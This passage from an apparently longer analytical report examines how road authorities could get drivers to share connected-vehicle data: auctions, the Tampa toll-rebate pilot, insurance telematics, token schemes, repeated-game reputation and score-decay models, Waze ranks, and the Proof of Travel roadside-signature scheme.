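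Even when drivers' minimums differed, the auction collected 83 percent of the data that a fully informed buyer could have obtained, in simulations with the five drivers above over five rounds and a range of budgets. BEACON, an auction designed for drivers who bid independently, collected 47 percent. In a second test, with 50 vehicles, the figures were 96 and 63 percent. Xu and colleagues based the minimums in that test on ride-hailing companies' surge prices, so the test shows how the rules perform with a realistic spread of prices but doesn't show how drivers would bid.

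A road authority would have trouble defending a rule that always puts the same people first. It also needs data from particular places, but this auction counts every data point equally. If only one equipped car crosses a rural bridge each hour, its driver has no competitors and could bid high without colluding. An authority could limit what it pays there by posting a price, which would also save private drivers from having to bid. Auctions seem better suited to taxi and delivery fleets, whose managers can bid for many vehicles at once.

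### The Tampa toll rebate

The Tampa pilot tested a posted price with private drivers. In August 2017, the toll authority offered volunteers free safety equipment and a 30 percent rebate on express-lane tolls, up to $550 per driver, according to TollRoadsNews' *Participating Drivers to Receive Toll Rebate* (2017). Traffic Technology Today reported that a year later the rebate was 50 percent with the same cap, and that drivers who used the expressway's local lanes could also claim it. Drivers had to spend $1,833 on tolls to reach the cap at the first rate and $1,100 at the second.

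A 2018 U.S. Department of Transportation factsheet lists a budget of $1,395,000 for the toll incentive plan, about 7 percent of the pilot's estimated cost of $19.1 million. Drivers could have received at most $880,000 in rebates, if the authority had recruited all 1,600 drivers it wanted and every one had reached the cap.

The number of willing drivers shrank at every stage. The figures below come from *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Independent Evaluation* (Zmud, Petrella and colleagues, 2022), except the number of applicants, which comes from USDOT's case study.

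| Stage | Drivers or cars |
|---|---|
| Applicants, according to the case study | 3,500 |
| Toll customers who expressed interest, according to the evaluation | 2,420 |
| Drivers who came to an installation appointment | 1,058 |
| Cars that received the equipment | 1,020 |
| Active participants at the peak, in December 2018 | 937 |
| Active participants in September 2020 | 651 |

The figures for initial interest differ, but all exceed the target of 1,600. The number of equipped cars fell well short of it. Organisers blamed delays of more than six months in the system that issues security certificates, the digital credentials that cars use to authenticate each other's messages. Many recruits lost interest while they waited, so the shortfall is poor evidence that the rebate was too small.

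Zmud and colleagues also report why people joined:

| Main reason for joining | Share of 1,058 drivers |
|---|---|
| The toll discount | 44% |
| Helping to make roads safer and more efficient | 28% |
| Interest in technology | 15% |
| Wanting to experience the latest technology | 9% |
| Other | 4% |

The discount was the most common reason for joining, but more than half of the drivers gave another one. Their answers don't show how many would have joined without the discount, and the pilot couldn't test this because every participant also got free equipment, which was worth something to most of them. Before using it, 58 percent said they would pay up to $500 to have it fitted, while 24 percent said they would pay nothing.

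The change in terms doesn't isolate the rebate's effect either. Installations were about 155 a month in April and May 2018. They rose from 64 in July to 165 in August, around the time the wider eligibility was announced, then fell every month to 39 in December. The authority randomly assigned which drivers would see warnings, but it didn't randomize the rebate. If it had offered different drivers different amounts, or offered some only the equipment, the results would have shown how many participants each dollar brought in.

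The equipment that drivers received as part of the deal disappointed many of them. At installation, 74 percent agreed or strongly agreed that the technology would improve their safety, but in the final survey only 23 percent thought it had. About nine in ten drivers who had received a wrong-way entry warning reported unnecessary ones. Concern about false alerts rose from 45 to 58 percent, while concern about privacy hardly changed, going from 46 to 44 percent. A third of the displays stayed off, which would have lowered ratings of the benefits in any case.

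Between the peak and September 2020, the number of active participants fell by 286, or about 30 percent. The surveys suggest that people who drove more than 200 miles a week were more likely to leave, which hurts data collection because their cars cover the most road. Zmud and colleagues could not tell whether drivers who joined for the discount stayed longer than those who joined to help, because the organisers did not track respondents' identities from one survey to the next.

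For a planned follow-up phase, the authority offered participants another 50 percent toll discount, again capped at $550, if they swapped their old unit for a new one. Those who declined could keep the old unit and its warnings. The authority evidently didn't expect the first rebate, or the warnings alone, to keep enough people in the programme.

### Insurance discounts

Some American car insurers offer drivers a discount for letting the company monitor how they drive. *Smart Auto Insurance* (2021) gives the example of Progressive's Snapshot programme, which measures a customer's driving for a time and rates how safe it is. According to the paper, many people stay out because they worry about privacy or see no clear benefit.

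In *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a major American insurer's voluntary programme, in which drivers accepted a short period of tracking in return for a possible discount on later premiums. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and participants drove more safely while the insurer was monitoring them than afterwards. This is stronger evidence than a survey because the drivers made real choices with their own money at stake.

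The first finding suits an insurer, which wants to attract safe drivers, but it would bias a traffic centre's speed estimates. Suppose that half the cars on a motorway travel at 95 km/h and half at 115, for an average of 105. If 60 percent of the slower drivers accept monitoring and only 20 percent of the faster ones do, the average among participants is 100 km/h. The centre would underestimate speeds by 5 km/h, and collecting more data from the same people would not correct the error. If participants also slowed down because of the monitoring, the error would grow, although the road might become safer.

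This bias arises because the discount depends on what the data show about the driver. A fast driver has no such reason to refuse a toll rebate that is the same for everyone, though she might still worry that the police will see her data. Acharya and Mekker's respondents were much less willing to share speed data for traffic enforcement than for driver information.

An insurer can stop tracking customers once it has learned how they drive, and use what it learned to set later premiums. But traffic data go out of date within minutes. If a road authority copied insurers by offering a lasting discount for a few months of tracking, it would still be paying for the discount after it stopped receiving useful data.

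### Payment in tokens

Platforms can also pay drivers in digital tokens, which are tradable units on a shared electronic ledger. *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (2026) gives the example of DIMO, a platform that rewards car owners with its own tokens for their vehicle data. DIMO is one of a group of projects that use tokens to persuade many people to supply equipment or data to a common network.

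Tokens could help with the start-up problem. A new network has little data to sell and little cash, but it can issue tokens that will gain value if the network grows, so early contributors share in its success. *DePIN* (2024) argues for this approach and adds that a token system can penalise participants who attack the network. Its evidence is the success of Helium, which provides wireless coverage, and Filecoin, which provides data storage, but neither network needed drivers to reveal where they go.

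Independent figures on what drivers earn from token schemes, or how long they stay, are hard to find. Earnings are also hard to predict. A driver who receives 100 tokens a month earns $20 when a token trades at 20 cents and $5 when it trades at 5 cents, for the same data. The price is likely to fall when people lose confidence in the network, which is when keeping contributors matters most. In the long run, the money has to come from customers who buy the data, as it would in a scheme that paid cash. Otherwise, contributors can sell their tokens only if newcomers keep buying them.

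### The case for paying

Payment is easiest to justify when drivers bear a real cost and the buyer needs something specific from them for a limited time. Examples include getting equipment into cars and collecting data on a rural road that few equipped cars use, where an authority can pay each driver a lot because there are few to pay.

Paying ordinary drivers for continuous data is harder. If a region with a million cars paid 3 percent of their owners $550 each, the most a Tampa driver could earn, for 18 months of data, it would spend $16.5 million, and it would have to spend that again for the next 18 months. Some of the money would go to people who would have shared their data for nothing. Suppose, as a rough guide, that only the 44 percent who joined the Tampa pilot for the discount would not have joined without it. Paying 100 drivers $550 each would then cost $55,000 and bring in 44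 additional drivers, at $1,250 each.

For some uses, roadside equipment may be the better purchase. Tampa's engineers learned that their signal-control software needed the position and speed of more than 90 percent of approaching vehicles to work at its full potential. The toll rebate could not have brought in that many drivers. Florida's transportation department instead agreed to pay for more than 40 video detectors at 12 intersections, which detect cars even if their owners haven't agreed to share data.

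A price per data point also rewards quantity whether or not the data are useful. A parked car that sends its position once a minute for eight hours earns as much as a car that sends 480 points from moving traffic. The buyer can refuse to pay for data from parked cars, but on a busy road the hundredth car still earns as much as the first while adding almost no information. Paying more where data are scarce would help if drivers cannot fake their location. Drivers who are paid to report events may also invent them, so payment has to depend on whether a report is true.

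The Tampa rebate avoided some of these problems by refunding tolls instead of paying per data point. Drivers earned it by using the roads the authority wanted to study, so they earned nothing while parked. But the rebate made extra trips on a congested expressway cheaper, and drivers who had reached the cap had no further financial reason to take part.

The effect of ending payments is poorly understood. Tampa's rebate was due to end on January 31, 2020. The pilot lost an average of 16 active participants a month in the 13 months before that date and 9 a month in the eight months after it. There was no sign of a mass exit, but the pilot ran until September, perhaps with the rebate still in place, and the pandemic changed how people drove. De Jong's experiment suggests that ending payments could reduce participation, because respondents who had already seen paid versions of the scheme were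 less willing to accept unpaid ones.

In AlSagabi and colleagues' formula, nobody shares when the payment is zero, because every driver has some privacy to lose and nothing to gain. That is too pessimistic for a scheme people trust, given that two-thirds of the Delft respondents accepted an unpaid version. The formula also leaves out each driver's record. A driver who has sent accurate data for five years gets the same price per point as one who signed up yesterday, and if they are equally sensitive about privacy, both leave as soon as the price falls too low.

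## How a record of past sharing can replace payment

A driver who takes the same road every day deals with the same road authority each time. If the authority records who shares data, it can offer drivers in good standing a continuing benefit, such as a lower toll, instead of paying for each message. It can then withdraw the benefit from drivers it catches withholding data. Game theorists call this a repeated game, in which a driver's choice today affects how others treat the driver later.

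### The value of the next trip

Suppose that on each trip a driver loses *c* by sharing data and gains an excludable benefit *B* from good standing. If the driver withholds data, the authority notices with probability *q* and, if it does, ends the benefit permanently. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of benefit on the next trip, allowing for the chance that there is no next trip.

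A driver who always shares gains *B* − *c* on every trip. With each later trip discounted, the total is

(*B* − *c*) × (1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = (*B* − *c*) / (1 − *d*)

A driver who never shares gains the whole of *B* but keeps it for the next trip only with probability 1 − *q*. The total is therefore

*B* / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*)) = *B* / (1 − *d* + *qd*)

Sharing pays if the first total is at least as large as the second, which means that

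*c* ≤ *qdB* / (1 − *d* + *qd*)

A driver who thinks of withholding only once arrives at the same condition, because she faces the same choice on every trip.

If the benefit is 20 cents a trip and the chance of detection is 5 percent, a regular commuter with a discount factor of 0.99 will accept a cost of up to 20 × 0.0495 / 0.0595, or about 17 cents. An occasional visitor with a discount factor of 0.9 will accept up to about 6 cents.

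The difference comes from how much each driver has to lose. Suppose sharing costs 10 cents, so that a driver in good standing comes out 10 cents ahead on every trip. The commuter's future trips count as much as 99 trips today, so her good standing is worth $9.90. If she withholds once, she saves 10 cents but runs a 5 percent risk of losing that $9.90, an expected loss of about 50 cents, so she shares. The visitor's future trips count as much as only nine trips today, so his good standing is worth 90 cents. He withholds because the same risk gives him an expected loss of less than 5 cents, which is less than the 10 cents he saves.

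| Chance of detecting a withheld trip | Highest acceptable cost, commuter | Highest acceptable cost, visitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 cents | 1.7 cents |
| 5% | 16.6 cents | 6.2 cents |
| 20% | 19.0 cents | 12.9 cents |
| 100% | 19.8 cents | 18.0 cents |

Better detection therefore does a lot for visitors and little for commuters, who already have plenty of future trips at stake.

Good standing isn't necessarily cheaper for the authority than payment. To make up for a cost of 10 cents, a direct payment has to be 10 cents a trip, but the continuing benefit of good standing has to be worth 12 cents to the commuter and 32 cents to the visitor. If the benefit is a toll discount, the authority would do better to pay for the data. Good standing saves the authority money only if it can offer something that costs less to provide than drivers think it is worth, such as parking spaces that would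 otherwise stand empty.

### When the threat of losing good standing fails

The condition assumes that the driver will return. A commuter who knows she is about to move away has less future benefit to lose after each trip. With the same 20-cent benefit, 10-cent cost and 5 percent chance of detection, and no other discounting, she would stop sharing for her last 14 trips, or seven working days. This hardly matters for most commuters, but on a road to an airport or a holiday resort, much of the traffic may be people who won't be back for months.

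It also assumes that the record lasts. If a car changes pseudonyms and nobody can connect the old one with the new one, the driver has no standing to lose. But a lasting record can also make drivers want more in return for sharing. By the formula, a commuter would need privileges worth about €41 a month just to make up for the €34 that de Jong's respondents wanted for having their trips tied to an account.

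Punishing drivers for withholding data requires an authority to notice when data is missing, which is harder than checking data it has paid for. It can sometimes detect missing status messages. If the roadside units at both ends of a street receive a car's messages but the one in the middle doesn't, the driver may have switched the radio off. Missing event reports are much harder to detect, because a driver who saw a fallen branch and didn't report it leaves the same record as one who never saw it.

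A radio may also be silent because it is broken or because a lorry blocked the signal. If the authority wrongly accuses an honest driver with probability *f* on each trip, the highest acceptable cost falls to (*q* − *f*)*dB* / (1 − *d* + *qd*). An error rate of 1 percent lowers the commuter's limit from 17 cents to 13. At that rate, the authority would also ban an honest driver for life after 100 trips on average, or about ten weeks of commuting, which few authorities could defend.

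Finally, good standing has to give drivers something that others don't get. If roadside units broadcast every warning to everyone and standing brings nothing else, *B* is zero, and so is the highest acceptable cost, however often the driver returns and however good the detection is. The only remaining reward is the admiration of others or the driver's own pride. An authority could reserve some useful but less urgent information for contributors, such as travel-time forecasts. But if the forecasts depend on contributors' data, the start-up problem returns.

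### Four meanings of reputation

Designers of vehicle networks use the word "reputation" for several things that motivate drivers in different ways.

*Public status* is a rank or badge that other people can see. It costs almost nothing to award, but it motivates drivers only as much as they care about it.

*Spendable credit* is a balance of points that a driver earns by sharing data and later exchanges for rewards such as free parking. It is a delayed payment. A driver who plans to leave can spend the balance first, so the threat of losing it has little effect.

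*Eligibility for privileges* is a standing that entitles the driver to a continuing benefit. The driver keeps this standing after using the benefit but can lose it through misconduct. The repeated-interaction condition describes this case. The privilege can also be a better position in a market for data. *Reputation-Based Sensing Data Collection in Vehicular Crowdsensing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses vehicles' reputations to set the order in which a platform bargains with them over data-collection tasks. The scheme still pays the vehicles, so reputation supplements payment.

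An *estimate of trustworthiness* is a judgement of how likely a vehicle's next report is to be true. It helps a roadside unit decide whether to broadcast a warning after one report or wait for a second. The driver gains nothing from a high estimate unless it also brings a privilege. In Wang, Su and colleagues (2023), *Secured and Cooperative Publish/Subscribe Scheme in Autonomous Vehicular Networks*, a high estimate lets a vehicle sell sensor data to other vehicles, which set a minimum score and don't buy from sellers below it.

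Using the same score for several of these purposes can cause problems. A driver who shares a lot of data deserves a privilege for her effort, but she may still be careless. If that score also determines how much a traffic centre trusts her reports, she can gain credibility just by sharing more.

### Waze's points and ranks

The navigation app Waze collects its users' speeds automatically and lets them report hazards by hand. According to its community wiki, Waze awards five points for completing a drive, six for a report, nine for a voice report and two for confirming or denying another user's alert. New users start as a "Waze Baby" and become a "Grown-Up" after 100 miles. The higher ranks depend on how many points a user has relative to others in the region. Warriors are in the top 10 percent, Knights in the top 4 percent and Royalty in the top 1 percent.

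Waze points give drivers little beyond public status. SlashGear's *What Can You Do With Waze Points* explains that they have no monetary value, can't be redeemed for discounts and don't change how the app works for the user, so a driver who never reports anything gets the same warnings as one ranked Waze Royalty.

There are two partial exceptions. Waze gives reports from higher-level users more influence on live routing, which treats status as an estimate of trustworthiness. Volunteer map editors have a separate set of ranks, and moving up earns them the privilege of editing a larger area. In the United States, promotion depends partly on the quality of their edits. However, the published points table for drivers lists six points per road report and no adjustment for accuracy, and someone who makes 40 drives a month without reporting anything collects 200 points.

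There is little evidence that the points change how much people report. Adornes and Muniz (2019), in *Collaborative technology and motivations*, interviewed ten regular Waze users and ten who also edited the map. Neither group saw the game features as a reason to share information. Nearly all the editors enjoyed using the app, and some mentioned the points, but their stated reasons for contributing were altruism and empathy. Regular users talked about reciprocity, and one said, "I collaborate because I use the information provided by others."

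The ten editors are a small group of volunteers, and people may not admit, or even notice, that a crown beside their name affects them. All ten had reached Royalty, but this doesn't show that they worked for the rank, since anyone who edits maps as a hobby will accumulate points anyway. A better test would be to hide the points from a random selection of users and compare how often they report with how often other users do.

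Drivers seem to share more when they have an audience. *Understanding Content Contribution Behavior in a Geosegmented Mobile Virtual Community* (2020) analysed Waze contributions in New York City and found that they increased with the density of nearby users, but more slowly at higher densities. The paper attributes the increase to having an audience and the slowdown to people leaving the task to others or finding that somebody has already done it. The slowdown resembles the volunteer's dilemma of the fallen branch. The Conversation's *People may become less likely to contribute to a virtual public good* suggests badges and game features as a remedy, but does not base this on a test.

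Research on other websites gives some support for using ranks. In *Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?*, Goes, Guo and Lin (2016) studied a large question-and-answer site and found signs that people contribute more before they reach the next rank. But answering a question takes much more time than tapping a screen to report a hazard, and the answer keeps its author's name on it. A hazard report is soon out of date, and few of the drivers who benefit from it will look up who sent it.

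### Cooperation among people who never meet again

The Waze user who reports hazards in return for other people's reports isn't repaying anyone in particular. Ana and Ben, who warned each other on icy mornings, could each punish the other for staying silent. But on a busy road, the driver who benefits from Ana's report will probably never get a chance to return the favour.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extended the theory of repeated games to people who keep changing partners. Even people who care only about themselves can keep cooperating, because if someone cheats one partner, others will punish the cheater. Kandori calls this a social norm.

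The first of Kandori's two main results is that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only what has happened to them personally. A member who has been cheated stops cooperating with everyone, so the next partner also stops, and the breakdown spreads until it reaches the original cheat. The prospect of this collapse can deter people from cheating. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, associate this kind of contagion with large groups, where people know little about each other's past. Small groups can watch their members closely and exclude a cheat directly.

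Contagion would work badly on a road network. If 1,000 drivers meet in random pairs and one stops cooperating, the number who have stopped roughly doubles each round at first, and after 12 rounds almost nobody is cooperating. A broken radio could set this off as easily as a selfish driver. Drivers would also have trouble knowing when to react, because a missing warning usually means there was no hazard.

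Kandori's second result is more useful here. If each person carries a label that changes according to a fixed rule, the community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members, provided they care enough about the future. A stranger can decide how to treat someone from the label alone, without knowing what that person did or to whom. A reputation score is such a label. A roadside unit can use it to decide whether to grant a privilege to a car it has had no contact with before.

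The result shows that cooperation is possible, but not that people will settle on it. If everyone expects everyone else to stay silent, silence can be stable too. Labels also work only if somebody is willing to act on them. In a community of equals, a member may prefer to overlook a bad label, since punishing its holder can leave the member worse off. A road authority can program its equipment to apply the rule automatically, although people may still press it to make exceptions.

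### Scores built from daily commutes

A 2011 proposal for the early years of connected vehicles shows how a road authority could maintain such labels. Many earlier reputation systems relied on neighbouring vehicles to judge one another, which doesn't work when equipped cars rarely meet. But most people drive the same local routes from day to day, so many of the same cars pass a roadside unit every morning, and it can build up a record of each one.

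The design assumes that roadside units may not have an internet connection, and works as follows:

1. A car registers with one roadside unit on its commute, using a secret identity that the local transport authority has issued. This unit, its agent, manages the car's score.
2. The agent sends a scrambled version of the identity to the other units in the region, so that the car cannot register twice and collect two scores.
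3. Other units along the route record whether the car relays messages and reports congestion or crashes correctly. Passing vehicles carry their encrypted notes to the agent.
4. When the car next passes its agent, it receives a signed certificate showing its new score, with a fresh digital key that makes it harder to follow from one day to the next.
5. The car attaches the certificate to its messages, so that any vehicle or roadside unit can check its score.

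The score changes each day by a simple rule:

new score = old score + 1 + contribution − harm

Drivers earn the extra point for a day without bad behaviour, which includes selfish acts, such as ignoring a roadside unit's requests, as well as false alerts. Under the proposal, drivers with higher scores could get larger toll discounts or faster internet access, which would supply the excludable benefit *B*. Without such a benefit, the score would help others decide whom to believe but give drivers little reason to share.

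The automatic point lets free riders build up standing. Suppose an accurate report adds 5 points. Over 240 commuting days, a driver who sends 20 accurate reports gains 340 points, while one who sends none gains 240. The silent driver would therefore earn most of the standing of the driver who reports, unless the roadside units could detect that she had ignored a hazard. The whole incentive depends on detecting selfish and malicious behaviour, which the proposal leaves to others.

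The scheme suits regular commuters, who have the most to lose. A visiting car can use its home region's score if the two regions cooperate. Otherwise it gets a newcomer's default score, and the local units keep no record of it because it may never return. People who commute between regions can have a score in each, and each region can give the other's score a weight of up to one half. This helps people with long commutes, but it also lets one region's mistakes affect the other's drivers.

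Other vehicles trust an outdated certificate fully until the next expected commute, trust it less for a few days and then reject it. This stops a driver from using an old score indefinitely after misbehaving, but it also penalises somebody who works from home for a week. The 2011 proposal includes no simulation or road trial, so it is not evidence of how drivers would respond.

### Reputation tiers and temporary punishment

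Permanent exclusion is a strong threat, but it punishes honest mistakes severely and loses the driver's data for good. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, models a more forgiving system for people who provide equipment to token networks like Helium. A provider is either in good standing or on one of several probation tiers, each paying at least as much as the one below. Providers move up a tier when they pass a periodic audit. If they fail, they drop to the bottom tier, even from good standing, and may also lose part of a deposit.

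Honest work is the best choice at every tier if

deposit lost + *d* × (future value after a pass − future value after a failure) ≥ gain from cheating / increase in the chance of failing

The difference in future value is taken from the tier where it is smallest, because the rule has to deter the providers with the least to lose. The right side is its largest value across all kinds of cheating and all circumstances. For example, cheating that saves €1 and raises the chance of failure by 5 percentage points requires a punishment worth €20. If the network audits half as often, the punishment has to double.

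Qazi proves that when audits record only a pass or a fail, no reward or deposit can prevent cheating that doesn't raise the chance of failing. A driver who doesn't report a hazard is no more likely to fail an audit if nobody else reports it either. Good standing can therefore encourage her to leave her radio on, but not to report what only she has seen.

Short suspensions deter little when detection is poor. Suppose a driver who fails an audit loses the 20-cent benefit for one trip and can then earn it back. With a 5 percent chance of detection, avoiding that penalty is worth only about 1 cent to the commuter, compared with 17 cents under permanent exclusion. A suspension of 50 trips, or five weeks of commuting, would raise the value to about 13 cents. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a driver whose radio has failed would eventually get another chance.

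Probation with many tiers can work less well than a fixed suspension. If every tier pays the same low rate, a provider at the bottom gains very little by passing the next audit, because full pay is still several tiers away. Qazi shows that the incentive at the bottom is strongest when pay rises to its full level after the first pass. In the model, one probation tier is enough, and more make sense only if something outside the model limits probation pay.

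In the model, relying on reputation also means the network has to pay providers more than their costs. In one numerical example, honest work costs the provider 10 units per period, the equipment could earn 2 elsewhere, and the deposit can cover only half of the punishment needed. The network then has to pay 13.5 on probation and about 24 in good standing, which is twice the 12 needed to cover the provider's costs. The extra pay gives the provider something to lose if it falls out of good standing. Qazi compares this to Shapiro and Stiglitz's account of employment, in which workers make an effort because they fear losing a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere.

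Without a deposit, the same formulas give about 33 in good standing. The no-deposit case is closer to that of a road authority, which can hardly ask commuters to put down money that it may confiscate. The threat of demotion depends on participants being unable to rejoin under a new identity, which is easier to prevent for a fixed antenna than for a car with changing pseudonyms.

### Score decay

Under the commuter scheme's rule, a driver with no recorded misconduct gains at least a point a day for as long as she takes part. After five years with 240 commuting days each, she would have at least 1,200 points. If a false alert loses her 20 points, she could send one and regain them in a month. A newcomer who behaves perfectly would need five years to build up the same score.

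*Decay* reduces the weight of old conduct. In the scheme by Wang, Su and colleagues, that weight shrinks exponentially with time. Suppose it halves every 30 days and a driver sends one accurate report a day. Her score levels off at the equivalent of about 44 new reports, however long she continues. If she stops, it falls to 22 after a month and 11 after two. She has to keep sharing to keep her score, and a newcomer who reports as often can reach half of it in a month.

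How quickly past sharing should lose weight depends on how often people drive. If the weight halved every week, a driver would lose three-quarters of her total during a two-week holiday and might not bother to rebuild it. The authority could avoid this by reducing scores for each trip without sharing instead of each day, but it would then have to detect those trips. The Proof of Travel scheme builds its measure from distance that roadside units confirm, which at least ties the record to actual driving.

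Old misconduct fades too, so a driver can recover from a mistake. To stop attackers from taking advantage of this, Wang, Su and colleagues give misconduct extra weight. Leaving out the type of vehicle, which also counts, their score is

(*P* + 1) / ((*P* + 1) + *g*(*N* + 1))

where *P* is the faded total of good conduct, *N* is the faded total of misconduct and *g* is a penalty factor greater than 1. If *g* is 2, a newcomer starts at 0.33 and one good report raises the score to 0.50. With 20 recent good reports the score is 0.91. One more adds less than 0.01, while one act of misconduct takes away 0.07. The scheme also adds credit for time since the last recorded misconduct, so a vehicle that sends nothing can still improve its score.

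### Ceilings and coasting

The score in the last example has a *ceiling* of 1. A driver whose score is near a ceiling gains almost nothing by sharing more, and one who has reached a fixed maximum gains nothing. Only the risk of losing her good score can still motivate her. This works in Qazi's model because one failed audit removes even the best provider from good standing. If the score never falls, or falls only for behavior the authority can rarely detect, she can stop sharing with little risk.

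A privilege that requires a minimum score also limits how much sharing it can encourage. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, a shared trip adds 1 point, a withheld trip that the authority notices takes away 1, and drivers with at least 80 points get a toll discount. A driver with 100 points can withhold data on 20 noticed trips without losing the discount. After that, even if the authority notices every withheld trip, she can keep the discount by sharing on every second trip. If withholding took away 4 points, she would have to share on four trips out of five, and if it took away 9, on nine out of ten.

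Without a maximum score, a driver could build up 1,000 points and then withhold data for hundreds of trips before her discount was at risk. A low maximum limits this reserve, but it also gives an honest driver less protection if her radio fails. An authority that wants continued sharing should set the maximum only a little above the score needed for the discount and let scores decay.

Relative ranks are another way to keep people contributing after they reach the top. Waze recalculates its top percentages every month, so the number of points needed for Royalty can rise and nobody holds the rank permanently. But if every driver reported twice as often, their order would stay the same and nobody would gain a rank. Most users also have no realistic next step once they have driven 100 miles and become Grown-Ups, because the next rank is open only to the top 10 percent.

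## Proof of Travel, step by step

The 2011 commuter scheme gave drivers a point for each day without recorded misconduct, so they could build up a good reputation without sharing much data. Under Proof of Travel, a car has to request credit by sending its data to a roadside unit as it passes, and it gets a signed receipt in return. A car that sends no data gets no receipt, so the authority doesn't have to detect missing status messages.

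Suo, Zhao and Sarma presented an early version of the scheme in *Proof of Travel for Trust-Based Data Validation in V2I Communication Part I* (2021), and Baichuan Mo joined them for the 2023 journal version. In the journal version, they describe the scheme as a whitelist, in which no vehicle is trusted at first and each earns its place by travelling. By contrast, systems in which neighbouring cars assess one another keep a blacklist of those that misbehave.

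The name echoes "proof of work", a method some digital currencies use, in which computers gain influence over a shared ledger by doing large amounts of computation. This burdens honest and dishonest participants alike. Travel is supposed to burden honest drivers less, because a commuter is going to work anyway, while an attacker who needs miles has to make extra trips.

### How roadside units sign a journey

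Suppose a lorry enters an equipped highway and comes within range of its first roadside unit.

1. The lorry sends a request with the time, its position and speed, and any event it has observed. It adds its public key, which anyone can use to check its signatures, and signs the request with a matching private key that it keeps secret.
2. The unit checks the signature and whether the data are plausible. It can refuse if, for example, the lorry reports roadworks on a road it cannot have used.
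3. If all is well, the unit sends back a *location signature*. This contains both public keys, the time, a hash of the reported data and a hash of the lorry's previous location signature, if it has one. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the original. The unit signs the whole record.
4. At the next unit, the lorry attaches the location signature it has just collected. The second unit checks that it belongs to this lorry, has not expired and comes from a registered unit nearby. It then issues a new one containing the hash of the old.
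5. This continues until the lorry leaves the equipped road with a chain of linked records.

Suppose the driver later wants to claim that she passed the second unit at eight o'clock instead of nine. If she changes the time, the second unit's signature no longer matches the record. The hash of the altered record also differs from the hash the third unit signed. To hide the change, she would need the private keys of the second unit and every unit after it. A thief who intercepts the chain can't use it either, because it contains the lorry's public key and only the lorry has the matching private key.

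Attackers can still share keys. If two cars use one identity in different places, their combined chain will imply an impossible speed, and the authority can reject it. A harder case is a lorry carrying ten onboard units with valid credentials, which could collect ten chains on one trip. This would be a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many false identities to gain influence or rewards. The chains can expose it because all ten identities pass every roadside unit together. Suo and colleagues cite earlier research in which detecting false identities with 98 percent accuracy required at least 15 location signatures from each vehicle. With roadside units 5.3 miles apart, collecting 15 signatures takes about 75 miles of driving.

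The chain is good evidence of where a vehicle has been and what it reported, but not that the report was true.

### From signatures to miles

The scheme turns each chain into a score called *verifiable vehicle miles travelled* (VVMT). In its simplest linear form, this is the total distance between successive units that signed:

VVMT = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ

The early version of the paper also gives some credit for the number of signatures:

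VVMT = *α* × total distance + (1 − *α*) × (*n* / *n*ₘₐₓ) × average distance between signatures

Here *n* is the number of signatures the vehicle holds, *n*ₘₐₓ is the most it could collect in the region, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Suo and colleagues want a vehicle that meets more units over the same distance to score higher, because it has shared data more often. But if the average is taken between successive signatures, the extra credit is tiny. With units 5.3 miles apart, a vehicle holding 45 of 75 possible signatures would gain at most 3.2 miles of credit.

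A logistic version makes the score rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off:

VVMT = maximum / (1 + exp(−*k*(*x* − *m*)))

where *x* is the distance travelled, *m* is the distance that earns half the maximum, and *k* sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

Radio faults and crowded channels can cause a lorry to miss signatures. The scheme can allow for this by accepting an incomplete chain and calculating the distance from the share of possible signatures collected. The paper's example is a Wyoming highway with 75 units over 400 miles. A lorry with 45 signatures gets credit for 45/75 of the road, or 240 miles, even if it drove all 400.

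The table shows how much of the maximum a vehicle earns on that road. The linear column treats 400 miles as the maximum.

| Miles confirmed | Linear | Logistic, *k* = 0.025, *m* = 200 | Logistic, *k* = 0.05, *m* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 8% | under 1% |
| 200 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 240 | 60% | 73% | 5% |
| 300 | 75% | 92% | 50% |
| 400 | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The same 240 miles earn about 73 percent of the maximum under the first logistic setting and about 5 percent under the second. The second setting slows down attackers trying to gain standing, but it also slows down honest newcomers. Under it, a commuter who uses 20 miles of the road each day would have 5 percent after 12 days and 99 percent after 20.

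VVMT counts every signature since the vehicle joined. A lorry that crosses the whole highway once therefore has 99 percent of the maximum under either setting, and a second crossing adds almost nothing. To keep regular users sharing, an authority would have to set the midpoint at thousands of miles or count old miles for less. The linear version has no maximum, but it lets a vehicle build up a large reserve.

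### An immediate reward and a vote

Miles add up slowly, and Suo and colleagues expect a rational owner to ask what she gets right after sharing. They add an immediate reward partly for this reason. Mileage also gives a crash report no more credit than a routine speed reading. The scheme therefore gives extra points for reports of important events, once the roadside unit has confirmed them by a vote:

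1. Vehicles near the reported event vote yes or no on whether it happened.
2. The unit discards votes from vehicles with invalid signatures, invalid chains or a VVMT below a set threshold.
3. It waits until it has a minimum number of eligible votes.
4. If more than two-thirds of them are yes, the unit confirms the event and sends it to the traffic management centre. The voters who supported it share the reward.

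The two-thirds figure comes from the paper's description and algorithms, but the paper's formula, taken literally, is stricter. It counts each yes as +1 and each no as −1, and the total must reach two-thirds of the number of votes, so at least five-sixths of the votes must be yes.

The threshold connects the two parts of the scheme. A vehicle earns miles over days or weeks and uses them in a vote that lasts seconds. A long-run record can motivate a driver only if it brings her an excludable benefit, and the right to vote is one. But it may not be worth much. If a commuter meets one event every 20 trips and gains 90 cents from voting on it, the right is worth 4.5 cents a trip. Once she passes the threshold, she also keeps the right even if she shares no more status messages.

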